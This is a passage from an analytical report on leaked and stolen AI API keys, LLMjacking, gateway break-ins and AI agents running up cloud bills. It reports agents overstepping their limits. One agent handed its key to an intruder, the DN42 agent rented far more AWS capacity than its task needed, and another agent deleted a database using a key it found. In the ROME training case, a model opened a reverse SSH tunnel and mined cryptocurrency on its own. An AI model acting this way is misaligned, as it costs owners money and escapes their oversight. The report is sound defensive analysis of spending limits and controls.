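Commit size may also explain much of the gap. From April, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as a human one. Per line of code, the two leaked secrets at similar rates.

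The count doesn't show whether the agent or the developer put the secret in the code, and GitGuardian stresses that developers decide what to publish. The agent's role is clearer in a case described in *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers. The agent configured a web application to copy a key for Gemini, Google's AI model, into the code that every visitor's browser downloads, without warning the user. Someone found the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges. The user accepted responsibility for deploying the application.

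### Keys in agents' settings files

Many agents connect to databases, search engines and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced in late 2024. A settings file lists the tools and often contains the keys for them. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

Several popular setup guides contribute to leaks by showing the user typing a key directly into the settings file, which may be in the same folder as the project's code. If a developer follows the guide and then publishes that folder, they also publish the key.

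The same thing happened with OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in January 2026. Within days, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in folders that OpenClaw users had made public. One secret gave full control of a financial start-up's server cluster.

Thieves know where these files are. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six days of visits to a set of decoy web servers. The visitors' software requested the usual ".env" files and AWS credentials, as well as the settings files of Claude, Cursor and Aider, three AI tools that programmers use. It disguised its requests as traffic from the web crawlers of AI companies such as OpenAI and xAI, switching between as many as 473 false names in a single run.

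### Copies in messages, logs and datasets

A developer's machine usually holds several copies of a key. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious JavaScript packages searched for secrets on the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the results from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including build files and the stored data of programming tools, so a thief could still find a copy after the owner deleted one.

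GitGuardian thinks the true number is higher, because the attack didn't search the folders where agents keep their memory of earlier work. More than half of the machines were servers that build and test software automatically, so being careful with laptops would not have been enough.

People also send keys in messages. AI-Radar's *Security Breach in Moltbook* summarises findings by the cloud security company Wiz about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A flaw exposed 1.5 million of the agents' keys and their private messages to each other. Some messages contained OpenAI keys that users had shared because they thought nobody else could read the messages.

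Datasets can also preserve copies of leaked keys. Many of the leaked AWS keys in Truffle Security's study were in datasets on Hugging Face. If someone published an agent's saved conversations as training data, any key in them could spread the same way.

### The theft from METR

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, lost a key in March 2026 because an agent handed it over. METR (2026) published its account that August.

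A METR researcher was running agents on a personal virtual machine at AWS. The machine held a key to METR's account with an AI company, though the key only gave access to publicly available models. The researcher had put the agents' control panel on the internet behind a Google login, but the application, which an AI had written, had a flaw that silently disabled the login. For several days, anyone who found the address could get in.

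METR suspects the thief searched lists of new websites for words related to AI agents. The thief asked one of the agents to reveal its key, and the agent did. The thief also added a login credential to the machine to be able to return later.

Over three weeks, the thief used the key to run AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* puts the commercial value of the credits used at about $600,000, which is nearly $29,000 a day. METR didn't lose that money, because an AI company it doesn't name had given it the credits for free. The company still had to run the models.

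Even if the agent had refused, the thief could probably have found the key, because someone who can add a login to a machine can usually read its files too. Keeping a valuable key off the machine would have been safer than relying on the agent to keep it secret.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed for so long:

- Its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies count for billing. Tests of unreleased models also produce many false error messages about usage limits, so staff were used to ignoring them.
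- METR's internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the AI company had refused for exceeding those limits.
- The credits were free, so METR had no natural ceiling on spending. At the time, it also had no way to set a spending limit on a key of this kind.

The last reason removed a warning that most other victims eventually get, which is the bill.

Once METR's staff realised that the extra usage didn't come from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine. They stopped the machine, replaced every key on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR and its security consultants concluded that the thief had taken only the one key. METR now reviews any application that a researcher wants to put on the internet, and has added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

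### Keys taken from AI gateways

A company with several AI applications may send all their requests through a gateway, a server between the applications and the AI companies' models. The gateway stores the keys to those models and can issue each team a "virtual key" that works only at the gateway. This keeps the real keys out of the applications, but a thief who breaks into the gateway can take them all.

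Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a gateway running LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. The gateway was open to the internet, so the thief probably got in through known flaws. A script then read the running program's settings, picked out anything labelled as a key, token or password, and sent it to the thief. The script had two backup ways of sending the data in case the first failed. The stolen settings included the gateway's database password, which the thief used to copy the stored records of models and virtual keys.

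In another case, the thief broke into RAGFlow, a program for answering questions from a company's documents. The thief changed the program to capture each new key when someone entered it, instead of copying stored keys. The program otherwise worked normally. An owner who suspected a theft and entered a replacement key would have given the thief that key.

Microsoft advises companies to give each team its own virtual key with a spending limit. This would help if a team leaked its virtual key, but it would probably do nothing about a stolen provider key, because the thief can bypass the gateway and its limits by sending requests directly to the AI company.

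Secret scanning doesn't help with these thefts either, because the key never appears in public. AWS is therefore unlikely to apply its quarantine policy, which now also blocks the use of AI models.

### How theft of model access differs from mining

Theft of model access, also called LLMjacking, is the use of a stolen key to run AI models at the owner's expense. Mining with a stolen key also leaves the owner with the bill, but the two differ in how large the bill can get and who notices.

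| | Mining with a stolen key | Theft of model access |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief launches | virtual machines or containers | usually nothing |
| How the thief profits | collects coins from a mining pool | uses the models or sells access to them |
| Which quota applies | processor cores running at one time | requests or tokens per minute |
| What the owner can see | new machines, often in unfamiliar regions | more requests to AI models |

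Machine quotas give little protection against this, as one small agency found out. According to InfoQ, the three-person agency usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, then received a $14,000 charge for a single day. Thieves had copied long-lived keys from one of its virtual machines and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models through AWS's Bedrock service.

The agency had only been trying out a chatbot. It had planned to use Haiku, the cheapest Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys had full access to Bedrock. In 2025, AWS had also removed a setting for enabling models one at a time, so every model was available by default.

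Mining on the same account might have cost the agency very little. If it had AWS's published default quota for new accounts, 5 cores per region, miners running in 15 regions could have cost it at most $75 a day at the earlier rate of $1 per core per day. Its limits on AI model use, whatever they were, allowed a bill almost 200 times as large.

The thief who stole METR's key also got access to its high usage limits for models. METR needs those limits to run large evaluations, just as an established company needs large machine quotas.

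#### What the thief gains

Mining earns a thief only about 2 to 6 cents for each dollar added to the victim's bill. A thief who uses a stolen key to run AI models they would otherwise have paid for saves the full dollar. Reselling access at a tenth of the normal price (a figure chosen only for illustration) would earn 10 cents, still more than mining.

InfoQ overstates the difference in speed when it argues that stolen model access turns into money immediately, while mining takes days. The thieves of November 2025 had miners running within ten minutes, and mining pools pay anyone who contributes computing power. A thief who wants to sell model access has to find customers, and the access stops working when the owner disables the key.

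A thief can also run AI models on stolen machines, so machine quotas matter again. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intruder who used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful machines in a victim's cloud, then looked for more graphics processors. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a group linked to China is suspected of running a freely available model in cloud accounts it had broken into. Because the model didn't run on an AI company's servers, no AI company could monitor how the group used it.

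#### What the owner can see

An account owner can look for miners by searching for machines that nobody recognises, but theft of model access leaves no such machines. The thief's requests look much like those from the owner's applications. In METR's case, staff mistook them for evaluations.

AWS's activity log records requests to Bedrock within minutes, long before the cost appears in the billing data. The owner of an account that has never used AI models can therefore set an alert for the first request. If an account regularly uses one model, its owner can watch for requests to others or, better still, limit the key to that model, as InfoQ recommends. Such a limit would have kept the agency's thieves to Haiku, although they could still have sent it a great many requests.

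The owner can end the theft of model access by disabling the long-lived key, whereas mining machines keep running after the key is disabled until someone shuts them down.

### Ten seconds from theft to use

The decoy servers that hrbrmstr runs with a colleague, Glenn Thorpe, also recorded how soon thieves try stolen keys on AI models. The servers offered files containing AWS credentials that looked real but had no useful permissions. Any attempt to use the credentials set off an alert.

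On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds later, it sent 19 requests to Bedrock for Nova Micro, Amazon's smallest and cheapest text model. AWS refused them all. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another credential and tried the same model, also ten seconds later. The post mentions similar runs in between but gives the ten-second delay only for these two. It gives the number of stolen credentials as 52 in one passage and 53 in another.

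The thief in Unit 42's experiment took about five minutes to try a key, including the time to find it on GitHub. Here the decoy server supplied the credential, so the ten seconds cover only the time between getting a key and using it. No owner could step in that quickly, and even credentials that expire after a few minutes would have worked.

A thief who wanted to use a powerful model wouldn't choose Nova Micro. hrbrmstr lists three possible reasons for the request. The thief may have wanted a cheap way to check that the key worked before selling it, to run a cheap model in bulk, or to find out what else the key could do. hrbrmstr can't tell which is right because AWS refused every request to a model. The visitors may have been one person or several people sharing the same software.

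Thieves still look for other uses of AWS keys. On 3 September, a different operator tested stolen decoy keys by checking how much email and how many text messages the account could send. The operator was probably more interested in spam than in AI.

### Thieves with their own agents

Thieves have also begun to use agents to steal keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes a group that used several agents together to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that this time included breaking into a cloud resource, planning the campaign and building its tools.

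Thieves have used fast scripts for years, as in EleKtra-Leak, but someone had to write them first. The agents in Google's case also did the preparation, so a thief may now need less skill and can adapt more quickly when a new kind of key becomes valuable.

In May 2026, two months after the theft, attackers also spent some time testing METR's public systems for weaknesses, relying heavily on agents. METR thinks they wanted money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced AI models. It found no sign that they obtained any private data.

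A larger campaign became known at the end of November. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* describes the theft of more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims, including keys for AI services, cloud accounts and databases. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports that the thefts took place over ten days.

IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) describes the software one thief used. Every three minutes, it checked public logs of new website security certificates, which show when a site is about to go online. It picked out sites built with Next.js, a popular web framework, and sent each a request that exploited a known flaw called React2Shell. If the attack succeeded, it searched the server for keys. METR suspects that the thief in its own case may have used the same kind of certificate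 list, though nothing connects the two cases.

CloudSEK calls the campaign AI-powered, but an ordinary script could carry out all of these steps, so the scale alone is weak evidence of how much AI contributed. The campaign's funding is more worrying, because each stolen key could help pay for stealing more. CloudSEK found that the thief used stolen resources for further attacks, and Fadilpašić reports that the victims paid for most of the operation.

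It is unclear what will happen to most of the keys. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, reports that the thief checked the valuable ones and stockpiled them. Owners who fixed the flaw but didn't replace their keys could still become victims months later.

### Mining on AI gateways

AI models have given thieves another use for stolen keys, but cryptomining continues, sometimes on the servers that provide access to the models. On 12 June 2026, the British security company Darktrace detected mining on an AWS machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The machine was a gateway with permission to use models on Bedrock. The next day, Darktrace saw suspicious use of credentials, but Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* notes that the company couldn't confirm a connection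 to the mining.

Other investigators have seen the same pattern. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz ran decoy AI servers for 90 days and recorded both mining and credential theft. Microsoft found miners on the LiteLLM gateway it investigated and on a server running Kestra, a program for automating tasks, but not on the RAGFlow server. On the gateway, the thief's software looked for rival miners and removed the scheduled tasks that would have restarted them.

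In Microsoft's two mining cases, the miners ran on the servers the thieves had broken into, so they could cost the owners far less than a fleet of mining servers would. A gateway's keys may be worth far more than its processor, but mining needs no customers, and a thief can mine on the gateway and exploit its keys as well.

The thief on Microsoft's LiteLLM gateway copied the keys before starting the miner. An owner who finds a miner on a gateway should replace every key the gateway held, because deleting the miner does not stop a thief from using copied keys elsewhere.

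## When the agent itself runs up the bill

An agent can run up a large bill without anyone stealing its key. It can rent far more computing power than its task needs, or repeat a paid action in a loop. It can also use computing power it already has for something nobody asked it to do, such as mining cryptocurrency. The requests come from software the owner chose to run, so there is no leaked key or thief to find.

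Different limits apply in each case:

| What the agent does | Example | What limits the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rents more than the task needs | a scan of a hobbyist network | the key's permissions and machine quotas |
| Repeats a paid action | an accounting agent with a broken record | limits on requests or spending |
| Uses existing machines for something else | mining during a model's training | the capacity of those machines |

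### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. Members register, then link their own servers to each other through encrypted connections. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 asked DN42's administrators to do the registration for it. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message, whose sender described itself as a "friendly AI agent" with a user who wanted an index of the network.

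The agent said its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories, which registration requires. It also had a deadline, because its AWS key would expire the following week. The administrators told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

The operator had given the same agent full access to AWS, according to InfoQ. The agent could therefore rent machines without asking anyone, even though it needed permission to fill in a hobby network's registration file. The key's expiry date didn't prevent the spending either, because a week is long enough to run up a bill.

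To index the network, the agent had to scan it by contacting its addresses and recording which services answered. Scans are fairly common on DN42, and Lan Tian writes that few members object to them. Most of the network runs on small rented servers, and members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

The agent chose five AWS machines with 48 processor cores each. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and functions on Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on demand. Its target was to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. Each machine could handle 22.5 gigabits per second, so one would have been enough even for that target.

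The agent described this setup in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates everything listed in a file. InfoQ reports that it then applied the template repeatedly and duplicated the whole setup. A CloudFormation request that names an existing setup normally updates it, but a request with a new name creates another full copy. The agent may have used new names, perhaps because it treated the earlier attempts as failures.

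The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and reported a card charge of $6,531.30, enough to pay for the $5 server for more than a century. The operator argued for a refund because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. AWS's customer agreement doesn't support that argument, but AWS reportedly cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894.

The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have chosen a smaller machine, but a key that could start only small machines would have limited the damage whichever agent held it. DN42's members banned the agent and decided that only real people could take part.

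### Why the bill was so high

The operator supplied the figures for both the original bill and the reduced one, but they can be checked against AWS's prices. At the round price from the quota example, $1 per core per day, the five machines' 240 cores would cost $240 a day. At the list price for this type of machine, about $2.15 an hour in AWS's Virginia region, they would cost $258 a day. The reported bill was about 25 times as high as these estimates.

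Running the same five machines for longer can't explain the difference. The agent first wrote to DN42 on 9 May, and Lan Tian published the amount of the bill on 13 May. Even if the machines had run for five full days, they would have cost less than $1,300.

The duplicates explain some of the rest, but probably not all of it. To reach $6,531 in a day from machines alone, the agent would have needed about 126 of them, with over 6,000 cores in total, running the whole time, or more if it added them gradually. With the higher of AWS's two published default quotas, 1,152 cores per region, it could have run four complete copies of the setup in one region, for about $1,030 a day. With the lower default of 5 cores, it couldn't have started a single machine.

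So the account had unusually high quotas, the agent used several regions, or other charges made up most of the bill. AWS also charges for load balancers, Lambda functions and outgoing data. The rate for outgoing data is roughly $0.09 per gigabyte for the first data an account sends to the internet each month. At the agent's target speed, that comes to about $800 an hour, so less than a day of such traffic could account for the part of the bill that the machines don't explain. But a scan of small servers may never have come close to that speed.

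DN42's members may also have added to the bill. Lan Tian's account has a section on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic and another on "tarpits", traps that keep AI systems busy with endless useless text. If these tricks worked, the agent's own choices caused only part of the cost.

The case shows that an agent with broad permissions can rent hundreds of times more computing power than its job needs. The exact amount is less certain. One DN42 member also suspected at the time that the first message was a scam and that no agent had written it. The case doesn't show how often this happens, because people are unlikely to write a long article about an agent that rents a $5 server and finishes the job. About two months earlier, a different agent had registered with DN42 correctly and then never connected to the network.

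People also pay for more than they need. According to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, Amazon overspent because it chose a top model by default and left the spending controls off. Amazon used Claude Sonnet. Claude Haiku costs a third as much, but processing the same amount of text with it would still have cost about $600,000, so a limit on total spending would have mattered more than the choice of model. Amazon called such cases isolated. They involved a small number of groups in a corporate workforce of about 300,000.

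### An accounting agent in a loop

An agent usually sends its task to an AI model, which chooses a tool. The agent runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, and this repeats until the model treats the task as finished. If a tool fails, the model receives the error and can try something else, which is often what the owner wants. But if no attempt can succeed and nothing limits the number of attempts, the agent can keep trying and adding to the bill.

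*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that an unnamed global financial company used to find and resolve discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value in a record, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent tried one correction after another. In less than an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive requests to other services and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

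The loop also disrupted real transactions, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases. A spending limit would have reduced the bill but might not have prevented the disruption. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply.

The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which reports what Google's security specialists saw in the field. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers it, but both articles rely on the same report, so they don't confirm each other. Security specialists mostly see organisations with security concerns, so a striking case from their files can't show how many accounting agents work without trouble.

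The reported figures work out to more than four requests a second, at about $3.30 each. An agent that waited for each answer would have trouble working that fast, so it probably sent many requests at once. Churchill doesn't say which services charged for them. Some requests may have included a long record of the agent's earlier attempts for an AI model to read, which would make them expensive.

The agent spent $50,000 an hour, about 70 times as much as the $720-an-hour mining fleet in the quota example. Machine quotas wouldn't have stopped it unless the requests started machines. Even an alert after ten minutes would have come after more than $8,000 in charges.

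Churchill therefore argues for checking a limit before each paid request. If the request would exceed the limit, the agent should stop and call a person instead of sending it. A limit of 200 requests would have kept the cost to about $670. Choosing the limit is difficult, because an agent that legitimately handles thousands of records at the end of the month would need a much higher one, and a loop could then spend more before reaching it. A limit on attempts per record would fit this case better, because a broken record would use up only its own attempts, without affecting the rest of the work.

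Software testers routinely feed programs corrupted records, and such a test could have revealed this loop before the agent had access to real accounts. Churchill also claims that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, since there was no attacker, but that is true only of tests that imitate attackers.

Churchill doesn't mention a refund. If the company bought the services from an outside provider, it would have to explain why it shouldn't pay for requests its own agent made and the provider answered.

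### A $30,000 bill without a warning

In April 2026, a customer trying out Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's more expensive models, ran up $30,141.33 in charges on Bedrock. The bill shows how a customer with alerts set up can still miss a month of unwanted spending, whatever the cause. It isn't evidence that agents get stuck in loops, because *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) doesn't mention a loop or make clear whether an agent sent the requests.

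The customer had turned on AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection, a tool that warns of unusual spending, 33 days before first using Bedrock. The customer set it to send an alert when spending exceeded the expected amount by at least $100 and at least 40%, and chose to monitor "AWS Services", an option that AWS describes as tracking all its services automatically.

But AWS bills Claude models through AWS Marketplace, its shop for other companies' products, and the tool doesn't cover Marketplace charges. AWS's documentation mentions this exception, but a customer would also have to know that Claude counts as a Marketplace product, which Corey Quinn, the cloud economist who criticised AWS's quarantine policy, called "unintuitive".

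Promotional credits hid the problem for longer. AWS had given the customer $8,026.54 in credits, which paid for the first weeks of use. When the credits ran out, AWS began charging the customer without notice. The customer's first warning was the invoice, which also included $675.07 for other AWS services. METR's free credits had helped hide a theft in the same way.

AWS responded that another of its tools, AWS Budgets, does cover Claude on Bedrock. The delay in its data would have mattered much less here than in the accounting case, where the agent had finished spending its $50,000 before a budget alert could arrive. The $30,141 built up over at most 30 days, an average of at least $1,000 a day. Unless most of it came in a single burst, an alert that arrived a day late could still have prevented most of the bill.

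Quinn buys most of his access to Claude directly from Anthropic, which bills in real time and lets customers set a spending limit for each key. Such a limit would work against both slow overspending and a sudden loop, as long as Anthropic enforced it quickly. It wouldn't cover services that an agent pays for with other keys.

Speed doesn't report a refund in this case either.

### Mining during training

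*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the clearest published account of an AI agent mining cryptocurrency without instructions. This happened during the training of ROME, a model for running agents.

The team trained ROME partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempted tasks such as repairing software, the system scored the results, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks required the model to use tools and run code, which it did in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep mistakes from affecting anything else.

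Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the team's training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and activity that resembled cryptomining. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an intruder.

The violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the model was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started the steps that led to the traffic.

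In the case the team found most striking, the model opened a reverse SSH tunnel to a computer outside Alibaba's network. Such a tunnel starts inside a network and lets someone outside send commands back through it. A firewall that only blocks incoming connections won't stop it. The team also found that the model had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for its training. The task instructions didn't include either action, and neither was needed to complete the tasks.

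#### Why a cloud key wasn't needed

The team had already provisioned the graphics processors, so the model didn't need a cloud key or permission to rent anything. Like a miner on an infected server, it could waste only the capacity of the machines it could reach.

Quotas and launch alerts can't detect this kind of mining, because no new machine starts. The bill may not reveal it either, because a company that pays for the same servers around the clock pays the same whether they train a model or mine. Mining can slow the training, though, and the company may then pay for more days. The firewall detected the mining because the miner had to communicate over the network. If the model had held a key that could rent machines, it might have mined on a larger scale.

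#### Why the model mined

The team describes the mining and the tunnel as side effects of training a model to use tools. But mining doesn't repair software, and the team's account doesn't explain how mining could have improved the model's score. It also doesn't report which currency the model mined, how much it earned or whose wallet received the coins. The wallet address would be especially useful because, if it belonged to a known criminal group, the model had probably run that group's software.

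That could have happened by accident. The team built practice tasks from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories, and some public code contains hidden miners. A model that installed or ran such code would have set off the mining without choosing to mine. The team believes the behaviour came from the model itself, and the tunnel fits that explanation somewhat better than the mining does. The full logs could show which explanation is correct.

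The violations recurred in several runs, but all the runs belonged to one project, and the team didn't report how many practice attempts involved mining. ROME learned from more than a million recorded attempts, so even a few hundred cases of mining would be a tiny share. We therefore can't tell from this episode how likely another company's agent is to start mining.

#### What the team changed

The team sorted the unsafe behaviour in its logs into categories, then built a system that planted hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks. The hazards could be in the instructions, the code or the tool descriptions. In one example, a model editing code gets a subtle push towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The team also produced examples of the model completing such tasks safely, for use in later training.

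The team gives no comparison of the amount of mining before and after these changes, so it is unclear how well they worked. The sandbox software also included controls on outgoing traffic, but the team doesn't explain how the model got past them or whether they were active on the affected servers. Tighter controls would help even if the new training failed, because a sandbox that can reach only the addresses its task needs can't connect to a mining pool, whether the model wrote the miner or ran someone else's.

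## Does the lesson of stolen keys apply to agents?

The lesson mostly applies to spending. Limits that an owner sets in advance hold down the bill whether a thief or an agent runs it up, provided the agent can't raise them. The comparison is weaker for noticing the problem and getting a refund. Spending limits also don't stop an agent from deleting data.

The argument has three premises:

1. What a key can spend depends on its permissions and the account's quotas, not on who holds it.
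2. Software can spend money faster than billing data shows.
3. Limits set beforehand therefore bound the loss from a thief and from an agent alike.

The conclusion is that an owner should limit a key given to an agent as if somebody might steal it.

METR found that thieves do steal some agent-held keys. In those cases the conclusion holds even if agents are nothing like thieves, because someone can copy a key from the settings file of even a sensible agent. The premises matter more for an owner who is sure that nobody will steal the key and wonders whether to limit it anyway.

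### Does it matter who holds the key?

When AWS receives a request to launch machines, it checks the signature, the user's permissions and the account's quotas, none of which depends on why the sender wants the machines. Railway, a cloud hosting company, has the same kind of interface. After an agent used it to delete a customer's database in 2026, Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway had handled the request just like one from a person's command line or an automatic deployment script.

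A thief is likely to use more of an account's quota than an agent is. A thief who mines cryptocurrency earns more from every extra machine and so wants as many as the account allows, while an agent has a task, and most tasks need few machines. Under the same quota, the worst case is the same for both, but the average bill will usually be much lower if only an agent uses the account.

An agent can still get close to the worst case without trying to, as the DN42 agent did with its oversized machines and the accounting agent did with its loop. The loop cost $50,000 in less than an hour, about 40 times the rate of METR's thief, who was trying to use the key heavily and was spending roughly $1,200 in credits an hour.

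Nobody has published figures on how often agents make such mistakes. If one task in 10,000 ended in a bill like DN42's $6,531, the average cost would be 65 cents a task, which a hobbyist could reasonably ignore. But a company whose agents did 1,000 tasks a day would get such a bill about every ten days.

The first premise is also incomplete because it covers only one key, and an agent on a developer's laptop may be able to read several. The agent that deleted the database on Railway used a key it found on the user's machine, so limiting the key it was supposed to use would not have helped. An owner has to consider the combined permissions of every key the agent can reach.

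Agents can now open new accounts as well. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a demonstration by an AWS employee in which a coding agent opened an AWS account from a single prompt. Such an account starts outside the company's organisation, the group of accounts its administrators manage together, so the company's rules don't apply to it. The possible loss is small at first because the account comes with $100 of credit, the user can earn up to $100 more, and AWS doesn't ask for a payment card until someone upgrades to a paid plan.

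### Is billing data too slow?

The second premise is clearly true of fast spending, because AWS billing data can be a day late and the accounting agent needed less than an hour. But some overspending is slow. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed Claude project and that this went unnoticed for nearly five months. A limit on the project's total spending would have helped in that case, but faster billing data would hardly have mattered.

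Launch alerts avoid the delay because AWS logs requests within minutes. InfoQ advises owners to set these alerts before giving an agent its first key, and to cover requests that start machines, run AI models or create a CloudFormation setup. The DN42 agent would have triggered such an alert on its first day.

Somebody then has to act on the alert. METR's staff had seen so many false error messages that they ignored the real ones, and METR has since worked to remove meaningless alerts.

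Software can respond at any hour, but it may shut down the wrong thing. AWS offers an optional control that stops a project's most expensive resources about four days before the project is due to reach its spend limit. It copies a virtual machine's disks and then deletes the machine. For a customised AI model running on reserved capacity, it deletes the weights (the numbers that training produced). The owner then has to train the model again, so a false alarm could easily cost more than the overspending.

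Blocking new launches is less disruptive than deleting machines, because everything already running continues. A sensible arrangement would block launches automatically after a suspicious request and leave deleting machines to a person. The block should be triggered by the activity log, because one triggered by a budget can arrive hours late, according to a practitioner quoted by InfoQ.

An alert that triggers an automatic block can also stop fast spending, so the second premise doesn't make advance limits the only option. However, some money is already spent by the time the block takes effect. If a launch request exceeds a quota, AWS refuses it and the owner pays nothing for it.

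### Can the agent raise its own limit?

A limit is only useful if the agent can't change it, and this is the weakest point in the argument.

Some agents need a lot of computing power. If an agent runs simulations on 1,000 cores every Friday, its account needs a quota of at least 1,000 cores. At $1 per core per day, a mistake in that account can cost $1,000 a day in one region. The quota still limits the loss, but the limit is too high to protect a small company.

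InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own account within the company's organisation. A rule can then forbid large machines in that account without affecting anyone else. AWS also gives each account its own quotas, so an agent that uses up its quota won't keep the company's shop from starting new servers. But the quotas add up, so twenty agents with quotas of 32 cores each could run 640 cores in every region.

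Limits may also loosen as an account's spending grows. AWS raises quotas automatically as use increases, and Amazon's coding agent Kiro has a similar rule. Teams can cap what they spend beyond their subscription, and the highest cap available without a special request adjusts to the account's usage history, according to Kiro's *Set a cap on overage spend, or pre-pay for it*. This is convenient for a growing business, but a year of careless spending can also raise the limits.

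An agent with enough permissions could remove a spending limit itself. On Google Cloud, anyone with permission to manage spend caps can lift one that has paused a service, and the cap then stays off for the rest of the month unless someone sets a higher amount. An agent trying to finish a task might treat the pause as a fault and lift the cap. On AWS, only a project's owners can change its spend limit, so an agent should not be an owner.

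Agents also shouldn't write their own permissions. AWS warns that coding agents asked to build cloud systems write permission policies "far broader than necessary". If a developer applies such a policy without reading it, the next program to use it may have no meaningful limits.

The third premise is true once it includes two conditions: the holder can't raise the limit, and the limit covers the charges in question.

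### The DN42 request under two different limits

Nobody has rerun the DN42 scan under tighter limits, so this example is a calculation of what probably would have happened.

If the account had a Standard quota of 32 cores in each region, AWS would have refused the agent's request for five 48-core machines, because even one exceeds the quota. CloudFormation normally undoes a new setup when part of it fails, so it would probably have deleted the load balancers and functions in the same template too.

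The agent might then have told its operator about the problem, requested a higher quota, or tried a smaller machine. At the earlier rate of $1 per core, a 32-core machine costs $32 a day. Starting one in each of 15 regions would have cost $480 a day, which is a lot for a hobbyist but far below $6,531.

The quota wouldn't have limited the charges for sending data. A single machine sending one gigabit per second to the internet transfers about 450 gigabytes an hour. At $0.09 per gigabyte, that costs about $40 an hour, or $970 a day, roughly 30 times the price of the machine. If data charges made up most of the original bill, a small quota would have reduced it by less than an estimate based on machine prices.

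Now suppose the account had large quotas, but the agent's key was valid for only one hour. The agent gets the key at noon and immediately starts the five machines. At 1 p.m. the key expires, and AWS refuses any further request signed with it. The machines keep running, because AWS checks the key only when someone sends a request.

The table gives the cost of the machines for one copy of the setup in one region.

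| Limit | Machines running | Cost by 1 p.m. | Cost by noon the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | five with 48 cores | $10 | $240 |
| Key valid for one hour | five with 48 cores | $10 | $240 |
| 32-core quota, agent repeats its request | none | $0 | $0 |
| 32-core quota, agent chooses a smaller machine | one with 32 cores | $1.33 | $32 |

The one-hour key does not reduce the cost of machines the agent has already started, which would reach $7,200 after 30 days. The key's expiry does prevent the agent from adding more copies after 1 p.m., which might have mattered in the real case. But it also prevents the agent from shutting the machines down, so if the agent noticed its mistake at 1:05, it would need a new key to fix it.

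An agent's temporary credentials often renew themselves. AWS recommends a login command for people whose agents manage AWS resources through the AWS command-line tool. The command replaces the credentials every 15 minutes, so the agent can keep working for up to 12 hours, but a thief who copies one set has only minutes to use it.

### Why an agent's mistake is harder to detect

Secret scanning won't detect an agent overspending with a key its owner gave it. The key hasn't leaked, so AWS has no reason to quarantine it.

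The signs that expose a thief may also be missing when an agent misuses a key. AWS noticed the November 2025 campaign because someone used the keys from an unfamiliar network to make unusual requests. An agent usually works from the owner's laptop or server. Its requests may be new to the account, but a developer starting a new project makes new requests too.

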